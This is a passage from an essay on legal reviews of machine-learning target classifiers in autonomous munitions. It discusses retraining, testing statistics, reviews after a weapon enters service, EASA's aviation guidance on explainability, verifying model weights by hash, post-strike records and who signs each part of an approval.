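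Alternatively, the supplier can retrain the classifier on pictures of tanks on many kinds of ground and excavators on sand. Retraining changes the weights, so every earlier result describes a different model. The testers have to repeat the desert trials too, because retraining can reduce accuracy where it used to be good. They also need new pictures, because the engineers will probably have used the 800 that exposed the flaw to help correct it, and a model may do well on those while failing on similar ones.

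Passing a test is weaker evidence if the supplier has made several attempts. A classifier whose true error rate is 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If the supplier submits ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one makes no errors is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The reviewer should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed, and should use fresh pictures for the final trial.

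The adviser then runs the attribution again to check whether the new version relies on something else instead of the sand, such as the length of the shadows. If it does, the review repeats. The reviewer can stop at any point, even if flaws remain, and approve the munition for the conditions in which it has done well.

In this review, the explanation helped the testers choose what to vary. They might have listed thirty candidates, such as haze, season, camera height and paint, and testing each with 800 pictures would have taken 24,000 pictures. A false alarm would have led to one unnecessary trial, but a reassuring overlay might have led the reviewer to cancel the trial on grass. An explanation may therefore be a good reason to add a trial, but it is rarely a good enough reason to drop one. Since no buyer can run every trial, giving one priority tends to mean dropping another. A buyer would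 reduce the risk of dropping an important trial by always running a short list of them, whatever the overlays look like.

### After the weapon enters service

Retraining continues after the munition enters service, and lawyers disagree about how often a state must then review it. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Buchan lists Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023), *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems*, among those who want states to review such weapons throughout their lives. Assaad and Dorsey also think one review before deployment is no longer enough for models that change.

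For a retrained classifier, these positions may differ little in practice, because on either view somebody has to find out whether the new version behaves differently. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. Suppose the old and new versions each mislabel 100 of the same 10,000 pictures. They may be wrong about the same 100, or they may have no mistakes in common, so that 200 labels have changed. Comparing the two versions picture by picture shows the reviewer how much has changed. Buchan's test doesn't specify how many changed labels would be material, but the reviewer could set a limit at the first approval, with a stricter one for civilian vehicles newly labelled as targets.

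An enemy may leave little time for testing. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes an exercise in which the enemy put tyres on its tanks and the sensors no longer recognised the tanks as military objectives. The solution was a software update. The article says armies may need such updates within hours, and asks at what point an update requires a new legal review.

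The weapon's function stays the same, so on Buchan's test this update might not need a new review. But a classifier that has learned to accept tanks covered in tyres might also accept a lorry carrying tyres. A computer can run thousands of stored pictures through the new version in minutes, but photographing the vehicles may take weeks, so a state that wants fast updates has to collect its test pictures beforehand. If the collection has no lorries carrying tyres, somebody has to think of adding them. An adviser could look for features inside the new version that respond to tyres, though an imaginative tester might find the problem sooner. The reviewer could also decide in advance which tests an urgent update must pass, and allow only limited use until a proper review is done.

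Sometimes people find a new use for software that hasn't changed. Assaad and Dorsey mention that Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that operators who experimented with it turned it into a targeting tool. They call this "intention creep" and think it calls for a new review. Comparing versions would not detect it, since the weights may not have changed, so the reviewer would have to learn of it from the users.

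It also helps to involve lawyers earlier. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, note that legal reviews typically come late in an acquisition, when there is little chance to change the design. They describe Athena AI, an Australian system that warns operators about people and objects they are not allowed to attack. It looks for signs such as protected symbols, injuries and surrender. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page framework for the system. They revisit it every six months to account for the network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. The developers can trace each network to its training data, its settings, its results on unseen footage and the requirements it had to pass.

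Most of this is record-keeping, which would be very useful to a reviewer. If a batch of training images turned out to be faulty, the reviewer could look up which versions of the network had used it. Roberson and colleagues also write that all the decision logic is visible to the user, and give the probability of blast damage and the AI's confidence as examples. Neither would show why the network took a raised arm for a sign of surrender. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Athena AI, and the paper doesn't report how often the network is right.

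### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Civil aviation regulators have long approved machines whose failure can kill many people, and they are now working out what to do about neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 (AIN, 2024). The paper is guidance and not yet law, and EASA warns that current technology may not be able to meet some of the paper's objectives.

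EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how an application produces its results. The suitable detail and time depend on who is asking, so the same system may need several explanations. Pilots and air traffic controllers need something short that fits their task. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want detailed information about the inside of the model and can spend time on it. A weapons reviewer's needs are closest to those of a certifier.

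Before any of this, the developer has to provide what EASA calls *learning assurance*, which is planned and systematic work to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with unfamiliar data. It includes checking that the data are correct and represent the conditions the system will operate in. EASA calls explainability "impractical" without it. For the vehicle classifier, the supplier would have to deal with the missing forests and excavators before turning to overlays.

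The paper then sets nine objectives for explainability during development and after operations, three of which concern explanation in the usual sense. Under these three, applicants list who needs explanations, work out why they need them, and document the methods that meet those needs. The needs should at least include strengthening the link between input and output, finding remaining bias and ruling out unintended behaviour. EASA names saliency maps among the possible methods for image networks, but describes this material as illustrative and expects it to change with research. A supplier therefore could not defend a saliency overlay by saying that the aviation regulator had approved the method.

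The other six objectives are about confidence, monitoring and recording. The system should indicate its confidence in an output, monitor both its outputs and its confidence, and check that its inputs lie within the range and distribution for which the developer has guaranteed its performance. In the munition, a separate program could measure the brightness and texture of the ground and prevent an attack if they differed too much from those in the approved tests. This would guard against an unplanned flight over snow, but it would not protect the excavator on sand, because sand and tracked vehicles are both well within the range of the tests.

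EASA has since moved towards binding rules. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drew up in response to the European Union's AI Act. In a 2026 paper, EASA advises authorities to consider assurance and explainability together rather than as separate checklists, and notes that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and process that produced it.

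Weapons differ from airliners in ways that make the comparison less reassuring. The 2024 issue covers only systems that assist people or work with them under their full oversight. A munition that selects its own target resembles the "advanced automation" that EASA addresses in a proposed third issue, where the human may not be present. A weapon also faces an enemy who will disguise targets and look for conditions that the tests left out. Airliners fly every day with recorders on board, so their makers get steady data on how a system behaves in service, but a munition may spend years in storage without producing any.

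### Access, records and signatures

Besides access to the model, the buyer needs the results of the supplier's own trials. Goussac and Liivoja note in the Lieber Institute article that industry may hold extensive performance data that a legal review could use. The buyer should ask for the pictures the classifier got wrong as well as the error rate. A reviewer who compares fifty pictures of mislabelled lorries may notice the sand as quickly as with any overlay. Assaad and Dorsey want states to make demonstrated compliance a condition of purchase.

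Access to the tested model is of little use if the munition carries a different one. Engineers can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the file of weights, and in practice the code will change if even one weight does. If the reviewer records the hash in the approval, a depot technician can use it to check that a munition carries the approved weights before issuing it to a unit.

After a strike, records should also let investigators find out what happened. EASA wants recording to start no later than the system does and to continue while it operates. The data should be complete enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and to show when communication between the system and its user broke down. An aircraft's recorder can survive a crash, but a loitering munition destroys itself, so it would have to send its last pictures, scores and version code to a ground station before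 impact. The enemy may jam the link, which would leave investigators with only the launch record.

If the pictures arrive and the supplier has kept every old version of the model, an investigator can put the same picture through the same weights and should get the same label. She can replace the sand with grass, or paint out the excavator's arm, and see whether the label changes. A stored overlay would be much less useful because she could only look at it. EASA notes that official air accident investigations try to prevent the next accident and leave blame to others. A military inquiry may have to both prevent accidents and assign blame, and people may be less frank about their mistakes if the same records could be used to convict them.

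Goussac and Liivoja describe a legal review as, in effect, legal advice that feeds into a larger decision. In their Lieber Institute article, they argue that if reviewers find the normal use of a weapon unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of using it. If reviewers find the weapon lawful, or lawful under conditions, the official who decides on the purchase may still refuse on military, ethical or other grounds.

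Kwik separates the developer, the people who acquire and evaluate a system, the commander and the operator, and gives each different questions. That suggests several people should sign for the vehicle classifier, each for a different part. The supplier would sign for the training data and the version code, and the testers for the numbers in the table. The technical adviser would sign for the attribution, including its settings and how often it is wrong, and the reviewer for the legal finding and its conditions. The commander who releases the munition over farmland would sign that reconnaissance found no excavators there that morning. When an update arrives, somebody also has to sign that the change is too small to need a new review, and that person should not come from the office waiting for the update.
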